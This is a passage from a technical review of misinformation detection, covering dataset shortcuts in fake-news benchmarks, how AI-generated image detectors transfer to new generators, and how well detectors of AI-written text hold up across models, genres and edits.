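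VERITE also leaves out much of what fact-checkers deal with. It excludes false claims with a merely decorative picture and pictures edited to deceive, because the image or the text alone is enough to settle those cases. That makes sense for testing whether a model can compare image and text, but a detector for everyday use would need to handle such cases. Balancing the data also can't stop a model from using memorized answers. The fact-checks date from 2001 to January 2023, and a general-purpose model's training data may well include them.

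### Length and source

A model that relies on shortcuts in the text can fail on a second dataset even when the task is the same. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) gives an extreme example involving article length in two text-only Urdu news datasets. In Ax-to-Grind, false articles average 117 words and true ones 35, because many of the true ones are short agency reports. In Notri-Fact, both true and false articles average between 160 and 170 words.

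Haroon trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on one collection and tested it on the other:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind | Ax-to-Grind | 93% |
| Ax-to-Grind | Notri-Fact | 50% |
| Notri-Fact | Notri-Fact | 95% |
| Notri-Fact | Ax-to-Grind | 77% |

The detector trained on Ax-to-Grind labeled 99.7% of the Notri-Fact articles false. According to Haroon, it had learned to treat long articles as false, and every article in Notri-Fact is long by Ax-to-Grind's standards. The reverse test supports this, because the detector trained on Notri-Fact scored 77% on Ax-to-Grind, which it could not have done unless the two collections shared some real signs of falsehood.

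Length is probably the main cause of the collapse, but a further experiment suggests that other differences between the collections could contribute. When Haroon cut every Ax-to-Grind article to 50 words and retrained the detector, accuracy within the collection fell by less than one point, so the detector didn't need the full difference in length to do well. Some difference would have survived the cut, though, since the true articles average only 35 words. Haroon doesn't report the decisive test, which would have been to run the retrained detector on Notri-Fact and see whether its accuracy recovered.

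(Haroon gives a macro-F1 of 0.005 for the failed transfer. This can't be right, because a detector that calls everything false on balanced data has a macro-F1 of 0.33. The accuracy fits the other figures.)

Detectors trained on two English collections in the same study did no better when tested on the other collection. In ISOT, all the true articles come from Reuters and all the false ones from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. A detector can therefore score 100% by recognising Reuters, and even a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 100%. The XLM-RoBERTa detector trained on ISOT was 50% accurate on WELFake, which draws on four sources, and a detector trained on WELFake was 50% accurate on ISOT.

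*Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) also reports a large drop in performance when no news source appears in both the training and the test data. Many image-text benchmarks have the same weakness because their true items come from a few newspapers and their false ones come from elsewhere. Length is easier to check than source, and Geng and colleagues checked it for the synthetic captions in M4FC.

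### Events on both sides of the split

A detector can also rely on the topics in a dataset. Hundreds of posts may discuss one event, with the same names and often the same verdict. If researchers split the posts at random, posts about the same event land in both the training and test sets, and the detector only has to recognise the event to label the test posts.

The largest event in the rumour dataset Twitter15 is the death of the actor Paul Walker. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (2022) shows that the words "paul walker" are strongly associated with the label "true" there. A detector that learns this association will do well on the dataset's other Paul Walker posts, but it will also tend to label new false stories about him as true.

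*It's about Time* (2023) compared random splits of several rumour datasets with splits that put older posts in the training set and newer ones in the test set. The random splits overstated performance for every model tested. The difference was around 10% on PHEME and Weibo, which have thousands of posts, and much larger on Twitter15 and Twitter16, which have hundreds. When a small dataset is split randomly, a single big event can make up much of both the training and test sets.

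*A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) tested an even simpler classifier, which used only an item's publication time. For tweets, it used the first three digits of the tweet ID, which depend on the time of posting. This classifier should do no better than guessing, because a date doesn't indicate whether a claim is true, but it did far better on Twitter15 and Twitter16. The effect was weaker but still significant on the MediaEval data, from which VMU-Twitter comes.

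Evidence is mixed on whether detectors do worse on later news. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* trained detectors on news from 2018 and tested them on each month of 2019, and performance did not clearly decline as the gap grew. One reason may be that reliable and unreliable outlets both covered the many events in the dataset, so knowing the event doesn't help a detector tell them apart. Another may be that the detectors were recognising the outlets, whose style changes little in a year. Splitting the data by date doesn't remove that shortcut, so a detector can score well on later news by recognising the outlet instead of judging the article.

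Some image-text researchers have for years kept the events in training and test data separate. *Exploiting Multi-domain Visual Information for Fake News Detection* (2019) sorted the posts in Weibo17 into 200 groups by similarity and put each group entirely into training, validation or test. *Multimodal Emergent Fake News Detection via Meta Neural Process Networks* (2021) also kept training and test events separate on Weibo and VMU-Twitter, but it split the posts on each event into two sets, one to help the detector adapt and one for it to classify. Automatic grouping can make mistakes, so two groups may still contain posts about the same event.

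Separating events doesn't remove everything that makes a benchmark easy. Shen and colleagues also separated events in Weibo26, so whatever let GAHR reach 89% accuracy from the text alone must hold across events.

### Do fully trained detectors transfer better?

Sharma and Patil note that they tested only frozen encoders with simple classifiers. An encoder that never trained on news might lack the features that matter, and a larger detector trained end to end could in principle find more general ones. But several results suggest that training more of the model isn't enough. Haroon fine-tuned the language model and still got 50%. HAMMER has 228 million trainable parameters, and the version trained on DGM4 still caught only 8% of the pairs with Midjourney pictures.

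Two papers report much better transfer. One of them, *A parameter-efficient three-branch architecture for multimodal misinformation detection with limited annotations* (2025), describes LADLE-MM, a detector that was 84% accurate on DGM4 and 80% on VERITE, with no VERITE items in its training data. LADLE-MM has 89 million trainable parameters. Its developers trained the last three layers of an image encoder and a text encoder, kept a third encoder for image-text pairs frozen, and trained a new network to combine all three. They first trained four copies, each on the DGM4 items from one newspaper or broadcaster, then averaged the copies' parameters and continued training on all of DGM4.

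A loss of only 4 points would be remarkable, particularly for a system that doesn't search the web. Many false captions in VERITE give a wrong date or place, which the picture often doesn't show, and a detector can't learn to recognise such errors from DGM4. The result does beat the 66% that a detector would get by flagging every VERITE pair.

The claim that LADLE-MM (79.6%) outperforms GPT-4o (67.5%) and about ten other systems on VERITE is weaker. The other systems' accuracies are all multiples of 0.25%, as they would be in a test of 400 pairs. A score of 79.6% is impossible with 400 pairs but possible with VERITE's full 1,000. The other systems were therefore probably tested on a smaller selection, perhaps with a different share of false pairs, so the scores can't be compared directly.

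*E-CaTCH* (2025) reports even better transfer between datasets. Its detector groups posts into events and follows them over time, so it uses more information than a single image-text pair provides. After training on Fakeddit, it was 88% accurate on both a dataset from India and one about COVID-19. After training on either of those, it was 89% accurate on Fakeddit.

The Fakeddit scores are hard to explain because that dataset contains many jokes and visual puns, and it isn't clear how a detector could learn to recognise those from posts about COVID-19. Only accuracy is given for these tests, and the datasets differ in their share of false items, so some of the agreement could come from the mix of labels.

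By contrast, Papadopoulos and colleagues' detector, trained on Fakeddit, was 94.5% accurate on held-out Fakeddit posts but 52.5% accurate on COSMOS. On the two-class versions of VERITE, where guessing gives about 50%, it was 48% and 54% accurate. This detector used frozen encoders and judged one pair at a time, so its results don't strictly contradict those of *E-CaTCH*. Running the *E-CaTCH* detector on VERITE would help show whether its design transfers or its test datasets are unusually alike.

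## Do image detectors recognise the output of new generators?

Transfer is easier to study with image-only datasets than with news benchmarks, because nearly all image-only datasets label the same thing, whether an AI model made the picture. When a detector does worse on a second image dataset, the likely cause is a new generator, different photographs or a different way of saving the files, rather than a change of task.

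### One training generator, many test generators

The usual starting point is *GenImage* (2023), a dataset of more than a million pictures. Its real images are photographs from ImageNet, an older collection sorted into 1,000 classes of animals and objects. The rest come from eight generators, which *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) lists: Midjourney, two versions of Stable Diffusion, Wukong, VQDM, ADM, GLIDE and BigGAN. The first seven are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older design that produces a picture in one pass. According to *RIGID* (2024), generators that take text received the prompt "photo of" followed by the name of an ImageNet class, so the real and generated pictures show the same subjects.

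The dataset has one part for each generator, and each part contains about as many photographs as generated pictures. Researchers train a detector on one part, often the one for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and test it on the others.

AIGCDetectBenchmark has the same design but an older training generator. Detectors train on images in 20 categories from ProGAN, an early GAN, and are then tested on 17 sets, eight from GANs and nine from diffusion models. The test sets include images from all eight GenImage generators. *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two detectors, Effort and OmniAID, exceed 92% accuracy on every GAN set but average about 60% on the diffusion sets.

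AIGIBench and OpenFake are newer and broader collections. AIGIBench includes images from GANs, text-to-image models such as DALL-E 3, face-swapping tools and systems that place a particular person in new scenes, as well as pictures from social media and art communities. OpenFake has a separate test set whose photographs and generators both differ from those in its training set. New photographs are needed because a detector can also wrongly flag unfamiliar ones as AI-generated. OpenFake also includes much more recent generators, such as OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro.

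Chameleon, which its creators released in December 2024, takes its images from online art communities. People who post there tend to show their best work, so the generated pictures are probably more convincing than anything a program gets from "photo of" and a class name. Guo and colleagues' comparison shows how much harder it is. All the detectors in this selection trained only on GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 part, and the table gives their balanced accuracy:

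| Detector | GenImage | Chameleon | AIGI-Holmes | AIGI-Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 82% | 60% | 76% | 59% |
| C2P-CLIP | 96% | 51% | 93% | 83% |
| OmniAID | 94% | 79% | 81% | 59% |
| PGC | 99.6% | 53% | 85% | 67% |
| PE-SMP | 98.6% | 96% | 99.7% | 96% |

AIGI-Holmes and AIGI-Now contain pictures from more recent generators. PGC is almost perfect on GenImage but close to guessing on Chameleon, so a high GenImage score is weak evidence that a detector will work on other pictures. PE-SMP, Guo and colleagues' own detector, is the exception.

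### What detectors pick up

Most generators first compute a small grid and then enlarge it into a full-size picture. Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, produces a grid of 64 by 64 cells, which a network called a decoder expands to 512 by 512 pixels. ProGAN enlarges its grid in several steps. Because these networks fill in new pixels by the same rules everywhere, they leave faint, regular patterns that a camera would not.

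A Fourier transform makes these patterns visible. It describes a picture as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness (low frequencies) to the finest detail (high frequencies), and gives the strength of each wave. A pattern that repeats every few pixels appears as a peak at one frequency. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Semantics and Fingerprints*, found vertical stripes in the average spectrum of ProGAN pictures and isolated spots in that of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They describe the spectra as

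*S*(photographs) ≈ Φ

*S*(generator *k*) ≈ Φ + Δ*ₖ*

Here *S* is the logarithm of the strength at each frequency, Φ is what natural scenes have in common, and Δ*ₖ* is the mark that generator *k* adds. A detector that has learned ProGAN's stripes perfectly can still fail to detect a generated picture that has spots instead.

Wang and colleagues argue that different generators leave marks at largely separate frequencies. If so, |Δ*ₐ* − Δ*ᵦ*| should equal |Δ*ₐ*| + |Δ*ᵦ*| for any two generators *a* and *b*. They compared the two sides for eight pairs of generators from AIGIBench and found an average correlation of 0.87. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because correlation ignores scale. If generator *b* left the same mark as *a* at half the strength, the two would overlap at every frequency, but the correlation would still be perfect. The poor transfer from GANs to diffusion models is better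 evidence that the marks differ.

The traces also extend beyond the part of a picture that a model was asked to change. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) uses 30,000 photographs in which a model repainted one region, typically about 4% of the image. It concludes that detectors rely on traces across the whole picture. That makes sense if the editing model passes the entire photograph through its decoder. A detector might flag the edited picture of the Averley square without responding to the added looter at all.

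A new generator can make all these traces useless. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, point out that a generator's mark depends on its trained parameters and on how it produces each picture, so it changes with every release. A company can cause this without trying to defeat detectors, just by improving the decoder to produce cleaner pictures.

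### Detectors built on large encoders

Many recent detectors combine a large pretrained image encoder with a small classifier, in the hope that the encoder's vectors contain signs of generation that do not depend on one decoder.

How well a detector recognises the output of new generators depends heavily on its encoder. Giakoumoglou and colleagues trained the same small network on the output of eight unchanged encoders and tested it on five GenImage generators absent from the training data. DINOv3 reached an AUROC of 98.8%, DINOv2 94.7%, CLIP 88.1% and V-JEPA 2, an encoder made for video, 69.1%. The DINO encoders learned, without captions, to give similar vectors to different views of the same picture, such as a crop and a blurred copy. CLIP learned to match pictures with text, which seldom requires information about fine texture.

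PE-SMP uses another encoder, the Perception Encoder. For each ImageNet class, Guo and colleagues compared the average vector of the photographs with that of the generated pictures, and found that the difference pointed in a partly similar direction across classes. Generated birds differ from photographed birds somewhat as generated trucks differ from photographed trucks. PE-SMP makes use of this in three steps:

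1. It divides the training pictures into 16 groups with similar vectors and learns two reference points for each group, one for photographs and one for generated pictures.
2. For a new picture, it measures in each group whether the vector is closer to the photograph point or to the generated one.
3. It averages the 16 results, giving more weight to the groups that the picture most resembles, and labels the picture as generated if the generated points are closer overall.

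PE-SMP takes its vectors from a layer shortly before the end of the encoder. When Guo and colleagues used the encoder's normal output instead, the detector caught 70% of generated pictures, down from 98%. The last layers probably keep what a picture shows but lose some of its fine detail.

The next generator may not shift the vectors in the same direction. A large encoder may also have learned what AI pictures look like from web images in its training data, an advantage it would not have with generators released later.

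More training on the detection task can make a detector worse at recognising images from other generators, and a test on images like those in its training set may not reveal this. Giakoumoglou and colleagues adapted DINOv3 to a set of AI-edited images and saved copies of the detector during training. Copies chosen in different ways all had an AUROC of 99.9% on held-out images from that set. On the five GenImage generators, the copy that did best on the held-out images reached 95.0%, while one chosen for its results on Chameleon reached 99.7%. They also used Chameleon results to choose their final detector, FOX, so its score on Chameleon doesn't show how well it handles unfamiliar images.

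### JPEG photographs and PNG fakes

A detector can also do well on generated images by relying on file format and image size, without learning anything about generators. Photographs in these datasets are usually JPEG files of many different sizes. Researchers often save generated images as PNG files, at the one fixed size the model produces.

PNG preserves every pixel exactly. JPEG divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the fine detail in each, leaving faint block patterns that remain when the file is opened. If the genuine pictures in a dataset are JPEGs and the generated ones are PNGs, a detector can learn to call pictures with block patterns genuine and all others generated. It can also learn to rely on traces of resizing, because scaling every picture to 512 by 512 pixels changes most photographs but not the many generated pictures that are already that size.

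DIRE is a detector that checks how well a diffusion model can reproduce a picture. Its developers had saved the real images as JPEG and the generated ones as PNG, and *RIGID* attributes DIRE's excellent published results to this difference. *RIGID* converted all the images to JPEG before testing DIRE.

Testing on other generators doesn't expose a detector's reliance on file format if real and generated images differ in format in the same way throughout the dataset. A detector that has learned only to recognise JPEG will then seem to transfer well from Stable Diffusion to BigGAN. GenImage has this bias, which *Fake or JPEG?* examines. *Where Detectors Fail* (Cao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) applies a common remedy, saving all of GenImage's generated pictures as JPEG at quality 96 before testing. This removes the contrast between compressed and uncompressed files but not the difference in size.

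Aligned training data, which pair each real photograph with a generated copy, solve more of the problem. Two detectors, B-Free and DDA, were trained on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and on copies reconstructed by Stable Diffusion 2.1. Given a photograph of the Averley market square, the model would compress the picture into its small grid, and the decoder would turn the grid back into pixels. The copy would show the same square from the same angle. If the two files also have the same size and format, the detector can't use subject, size or compression to tell them apart, so it has to learn the changes the model made to the pixels.

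Training on aligned data prevents a detector from mistaking JPEG compression for a sign of authenticity. But the detector still learns from only one family of models, so it can't learn the marks left by a decoder that doesn't exist yet.

Compression and resizing also make detection harder, because they remove fine detail, which contains many of the traces that generators leave. JPEG rounds off this detail, and shrinking a picture merges neighbouring pixels. When Guo and colleagues compressed GenImage's test pictures to JPEG quality 50, which is fairly strong, PE-SMP's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 93.2%. The next best detector reached only 71%. Because all the pictures were compressed this way, PE-SMP's result can't come just from telling JPEG from PNG. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that FOX also held up better than the detectors they compared it with when images were compressed or shrunk.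 They suggest this may be because DINOv3 was trained on altered copies of the same picture.

### A test on 33 generators

Giakoumoglou and colleagues also ran the broadest recent test. They collected 25,258 pictures from 33 generators, including video generators such as Sora 2, and 5,000 photographs from five sources, including ImageNet and COCO. Twenty of the generators came from OpenFake. They tested seven detectors as released and five they had trained themselves, including FOX.

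B-Free was the most accurate of the seven released detectors, with an average of 87%. The other six averaged between 41% and 81%. B-Free's accuracy varied widely between generators. It was 98.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 72.1% on GPT-Image-2 and 60.2% on GPT-Image-1.5.

B-Free does worse on GPT-Image-2 than on GPT-Image-1.5, even though its accuracy is higher in the last two figures. Those accuracies are not balanced. The test has 1,000 pictures from GPT-Image-1.5 but only 474 from GPT-Image-2, and each set is compared with 1,000 photographs at a time. Calling every picture genuine would therefore give 50% accuracy for GPT-Image-1.5 and 68% for GPT-Image-2.

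Recall can be estimated from the published accuracies because the photographs are the same for every generator. B-Free's 99% accuracy on Stable Diffusion XL means it wrongly flagged at most 2% of the photographs. Its other errors must be generated pictures that it missed. The same reasoning shows that FOX wrongly flagged less than 1% of the photographs.

| Generator | Accuracy of calling everything genuine | B-Free: accuracy | B-Free: approximate recall | FOX: accuracy | FOX: approximate recall |
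|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 50% | 98.9% | 99% | 99.7% | over 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 50% | 78.2% | 57% | 84.1% | 68% |
| Adobe Firefly | 50% | 98.6% | 98% | 58.7% | 18% |
| Midjourney 7 | 50% | 77.0% | 55% | 79.2% | 59% |
| Seedream 5.0 | 73% | 96.9% | 91% | 97.2% | 90% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 72% | 92.9% | 77% | 89.3% | 62% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 50% | 60.2% | 21% | 72.9% | 46% |
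| GPT-Image-2 | 68% | 72.1% | 15% | 76.3% | 27% |
| FLUX.2 Klein | 50% | 51.2% | 3% | 53.8% | 8% |

B-Free detected roughly one in five images from GPT-Image-1.5, one in seven from GPT-Image-2 and almost none from FLUX.2 Klein. This is consistent with its training on reconstructions by Stable Diffusion 2.1, since it does best on older versions of Stable Diffusion. But a generator's age doesn't reliably predict how well B-Free detects its images. B-Free detected about nine in ten images from the recent Seedream 5.0 and just over half of those from the older Stable Diffusion 3.

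FOX has the best average accuracy (about 90%) and AUROC (96%) in the test. Its training data consist almost entirely of pictures edited by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a small share from GPT-Image-1. None of the 33 generators in the test is in the training data. FOX missed more than half of the pictures from GPT-Image-1.5 and more than half from GPT-Image-2, even though both models are successors of GPT-Image-1.

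Some of these misses come from the threshold. FOX's AUROC was 90% on Firefly and 91% on GPT-Image-2, so it usually gave generated pictures higher scores than photographs, but most of those scores were still below the 0.5 threshold. Someone with labelled examples from those generators could lower the threshold and catch many more, but nobody has such examples when a generator is new.

Changing the threshold would not make FOX or B-Free accurate on FLUX.2 Klein, where FOX had an AUROC of 54% and B-Free had 45%, slightly worse than guessing. DeFake did best on that generator, with an AUROC of 87%, although its average accuracy over all 33 generators was only 77%. A newsroom that chose the detector with the highest average accuracy would have one that can barely tell FLUX.2 Klein images from real ones.

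Giakoumoglou and colleagues also looked separately at the 14 generators released after Chameleon's images became public. FOX's average AUROC on these was 93%, three points lower than on the full set. DINO-MAC, another detector built on DINOv3 and trained on the same data, dropped from 92% to 86%. On average, detectors have not collapsed on new generators. But results for individual generators range from nearly perfect to useless, and someone checking a particular picture usually doesn't know which generator made it.

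### Does PE-SMP solve the problem?

PE-SMP's scores seem far higher than those of other detectors. Guo and colleagues trained it on images from a single 2022 generator, and it was 99.7% accurate on AIGI-Holmes, which covers ten recent generators, and 96.0% accurate on AIGI-Now, which covers nine.

The two results are compatible, because the larger test did not include PE-SMP and the table of results on AIGI-Holmes and AIGI-Now did not include B-Free or FOX. The generators probably differ too. B-Free and FOX did worst on GPT-Image-2 and FLUX.2 Klein, which most likely came out too late to be included in AIGI-Holmes (2025) or AIGI-Now (December 2025).

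AIGI-Holmes may also be an easy test. C2P-CLIP, which scored 51% on Chameleon, reached 93% on AIGI-Holmes after learning from Stable Diffusion 1.4 images. The generators in AIGI-Holmes may leave traces similar to Stable Diffusion's, or its real and fake files may differ in some way unrelated to the generators. AIGI-Now is harder. Most earlier detectors scored between 59% and 76% on it, so PE-SMP's 96% there is the more impressive result.

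PE-SMP seems to be a real improvement, because it also did well on Chameleon, where the earlier detectors mostly failed. Much of the improvement seems to come from its encoder. When Guo and colleagues put the same classifier on a large version of DINOv3, the encoder behind FOX, it averaged 85% accuracy over their seven test collections, compared with 97% for PE-SMP. The comparison isn't perfectly fair to FOX, which also adapted the encoder.

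A near-perfect score on some unfamiliar generators doesn't guarantee a good score on others. FOX had an AUROC of 99.7% on the five GenImage generators but 54% on FLUX.2 Klein. PE-SMP's results also vary by generator. When Guo and colleagues trained it on ProGAN for AIGCDetectBenchmark, its accuracy averaged 97% over the 17 test sets but was only 77% on Midjourney, where two older detectors reached 94% and 77%.

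A minor design choice can also make PE-SMP's threshold unreliable. With 16 groups of pictures, PE-SMP is 96% accurate on Chameleon, but with 64 groups it is 74% accurate. Average precision, which like AUROC measures ranking and needs no threshold, stays at about 99%. PE-SMP therefore ranks the pictures almost perfectly either way, and its accuracy falls because the scores shift relative to the threshold. Sixteen was the best of the four numbers tried on Chameleon. If that result influenced the choice, the 96% is slightly inflated.

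PE-SMP should next be tested on images from GPT-Image-2 and FLUX.2 Klein. Until someone does this, its results of 96% to 99.7% should count as evidence only about 2025 generators, and the failures of B-Free and FOX should not be generalised to other detectors.

Even the larger test, which covers 33 generators, already lacks Google's Nano Banana 2 and GPT Image 2.5. TechRadar's *‘Now, almost every image looks flat or cartoonish’* compares Nano Banana 2 with ChatGPT, and Slop Sense's *Reality Check*, a browser game about telling photographs from AI pictures, credits its generated images to GPT Image 2.5.

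### How well do people do?

People have also become worse at recognising generated pictures. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, by Das for the research group Epoch AI, reports that US adults identified images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, reports that more than 12,500 players of an online game were right in 62% of about 287,000 judgements.

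Recall is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate. B-Free caught only about 15% of GPT-Image-2's pictures, but it wrongly flagged at most 2% of the photographs. People's 54% therefore doesn't show that they are better detectors, since guessing by coin toss would catch half of the generated pictures and wrongly flag half of the photographs. Like B-Free, the graduate students who judged MiRAGeNews missed more than half of the generated pairs, but they did much better than a coin toss because they seldom flagged genuine ones.

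## Can AI-written news be detected when the language model is new?

Like image detectors, detectors of AI-written text have difficulty because companies keep releasing models that were missing from their training data. In tests from 2026, the best commercial detectors almost never mistook human writing for AI writing, but they caught anywhere from less than a quarter to all of the AI-written text, depending on the language model and the kind of text.

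### Where the texts come from

Researchers usually collect texts that people wrote before ChatGPT and have language models write new texts on the same subjects. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave 11 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the titles of about 15,000 English documents in eight categories, including news. RAID contains more than 6 million texts, including versions altered automatically in 11 ways, such as adding misspellings or replacing letters with lookalikes from another alphabet.

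*M4* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2023) covers seven languages but includes news only in Bulgarian, Indonesian and Urdu. Language models generated news briefs from headlines. The human-written Bulgarian articles come from a collection of true and fake news, and M4 labels them all simply as human.

Roy, Imanpour and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection*, gave six models the abstracts of New York Times articles. The dataset has 51,181 articles, excluding the 7,321 abstracts that they count in their total of 58,502 texts. Their detector was 58% accurate. If the test had the same mix as the dataset, labelling every article as AI-written would have been 86% accurate, so the low score is weak evidence that the task is hard.

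Such datasets tend to use simple instructions. *TSM-Bench* (2026) gives "Write a news article with the following headline" as an example from MAGE, another benchmark. A reporter is more likely to paste in notes or a finished draft and ask for a better version.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) pools 24 public datasets, some of which contain news, and records separately who supplied the ideas and who wrote the prose.

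| Dataset | Human texts | AI-written texts | Mixed or edited texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | 14,971 | 509,014 before alterations, by 11 models | Automatic alterations only |
| M4 | 35,798 | 112,097, by six models | None |
| New York Times articles of Roy and colleagues | 7,295 | 43,886, by six models | None |
| Collection of Desai and colleagues | 11,689 | 16,149 | 8,539 with human ideas in AI prose, 50 with AI ideas in human prose |

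### Predictability tests and trained classifiers

A language model writes by estimating how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, then usually choosing a likely one. A predictability test uses a model to measure how probable each token in a finished text was. People choose improbable words more often than models do.

Suppose a chatbot's report on the Averley flood says that the river "flooded the market square", and the model used for the test gives these four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.4. A local reporter writes that it "swallowed the fishmongers' stalls", with probabilities of 0.02, 0.5, 0.04 and 0.1. The average surprise per word, known as log-perplexity, is

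log PPL = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

where *n* is the number of words and *p*ᵢ the probability of each. It is 0.80 for the chatbot and 2.53 for the reporter. With a threshold of 1.5, the test would label the first phrase as AI-written and the second as human.

This test fails if someone asks the chatbot for something odd, such as a report that Averley has elected a capybara as mayor, because even a model's version will contain improbable words. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) calls this the "capybara problem". Its method, Binoculars, uses two models and divides the surprise by the amount to be expected at that point in the text:

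*B* = log PPL / log X-PPL

The denominator measures how surprising one model's next-word predictions are under the other model, averaged over the text. If the capybara report has a surprise of 2.1 and an expected surprise of 2.8, *B* is 0.75. If the expected surprise for the reporter's phrase is 2.2, *B* is 1.15. A threshold of 0.9 separates the two, while surprise alone would have classified both as human-written.

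DetectGPT, an earlier method, rewrites a text slightly and checks how much less probable the new versions are than the original. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) avoids the rewriting by examining the probabilities at each word.

Trained classifiers, including the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero, learn from labelled human and AI texts. Researchers often build theirs from a small language model such as RoBERTa. These classifiers can learn shortcuts. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) describes an AI-written report of a fictionalised trial that one classifier gave a 0.02% chance of being AI-written. The name of an invented tourist, "Harding", contributed most to the human verdict. This weakness matters for news detection because fabricated stories often contain invented names.

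### Recall on older and newer models

Detectors are easiest to compare at the same false-positive rate. Dugan and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of human texts, then measured recall. These are some of their results on news:

| Detector | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 texts | 99.6% | 69% | 42% | 64% |
| RADAR, another trained classifier | 81% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 66% |
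| GPTZero | 28% | 100% | 100% | 19% |

GPTZero did badly on the oldest model, so a detector can fail on old models as well as new ones. Detection also depends on how the model's words are selected. Binoculars detected every GPT-4 news text when GPT-4 always used the most probable word, but only 0.1% of Mistral's when Mistral sampled words at random according to their probabilities, with a penalty for repetition. Binoculars tests how predictable a text is, and Mistral's settings make text less predictable.

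The best evidence on successive models comes from scientific abstracts. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts. They trained detectors on text from each company's earlier models and tested them on text from its next one. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall was above 85% for 18 of the 20 models that had a predecessor in the study. It was 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary had changed most.

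Detectors trained only on the newest models can miss text from older ones. Those trained on GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. When 23 detectors were run together, one for each model, they caught nearly all the AI rewrites but also flagged 12% of human abstracts as AI-written. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged under 1% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

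Commercial detectors have had very different results on recent models. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two of them on news, Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts and research abstracts, while *SnapJudge* (2026) used mathematical papers. Desai and colleagues also tested general-purpose models by asking them who wrote a text.

| Texts | Detector | AI-written texts caught | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
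| Four kinds, including news, by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Pangram and GPTZero | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Abstracts rewritten by 23 models | Pangram 3.3.2 | 20% to 94%, depending on the model | 1 of 5,000 |
| Mathematical passages by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | Pangram 4 | At most 25% | Not tested |
| The 24 pooled datasets | Pangram 4.1 | 97% | 0 of 9,687 |
| The 24 pooled datasets | Gemini 4 Carbon | 97% | 1 of 9,687 |

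Part of the difference is probably due to the task. A model's own style can show more when it writes a whole article from a headline than when it rewrites an abstract, where the content and technical terms are fixed. A newsroom that has a chatbot rework a press release is doing something closer to rewriting an abstract, so the perfect score in the first row may be too optimistic for news. Results also depend on the detector's version, and Pangram withdrew version 3.3.2 in September 2026.

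General-purpose models have quickly become better at telling who wrote a document's prose. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o was 55% accurate and Claude Fable 5.2 was 94% accurate. The improvement probably doesn't come from memorising benchmark texts, because the detectors were at most 3.4% less accurate on 200 stories that postdate their training data.

Desai and colleagues also tested the models on 1,000 news articles published after all the models had been released. The leading models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of the articles. But nobody knows whether people or AI wrote them, and two detectors could agree because both fail to detect text from the same new model. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs.

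### Other languages, short texts and edited drafts

A threshold that gives few false alarms on one collection may give many on another. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested an open version of the Pangram detector with a threshold set for 1% false positives on benchmark texts. The detector flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before AI text was common, and 28.5% of bilingual pages.

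Genre also affects how often detectors wrongly flag human texts. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that a Russian detector wrongly flagged 4.1% of news texts and 31% of texts written to rank well in search engines when the genre being tested was left out of its training data. The news sample had only 392 texts, so the true rate for news could be anywhere from 1.5% to 9%. *NormDetect* (2026) checks false positives on separate human texts because a threshold that is right for a whole website can flag far too much in one section.

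Short texts give a detector less evidence. If a detector averages how predictable each word is, that average varies about twice as much by chance when the text has a quarter as many words. M4 leaves out texts shorter than about 1,000 characters because OpenAI's detector performed poorly on them, so M4 scores don't apply to headlines, captions or most social media posts.

Editing a text hurts predictability tests more than other detectors. When Dugan and colleagues replaced some words with synonyms, the recall of Binoculars, a predictability test, fell from 80% to 44%, while GPTZero's fell from 67% to 61%. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) contains Chinese texts that models partly wrote or rewrote. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a simple predictability test was 52.5% accurate on its lightly rewritten texts, barely better than guessing.

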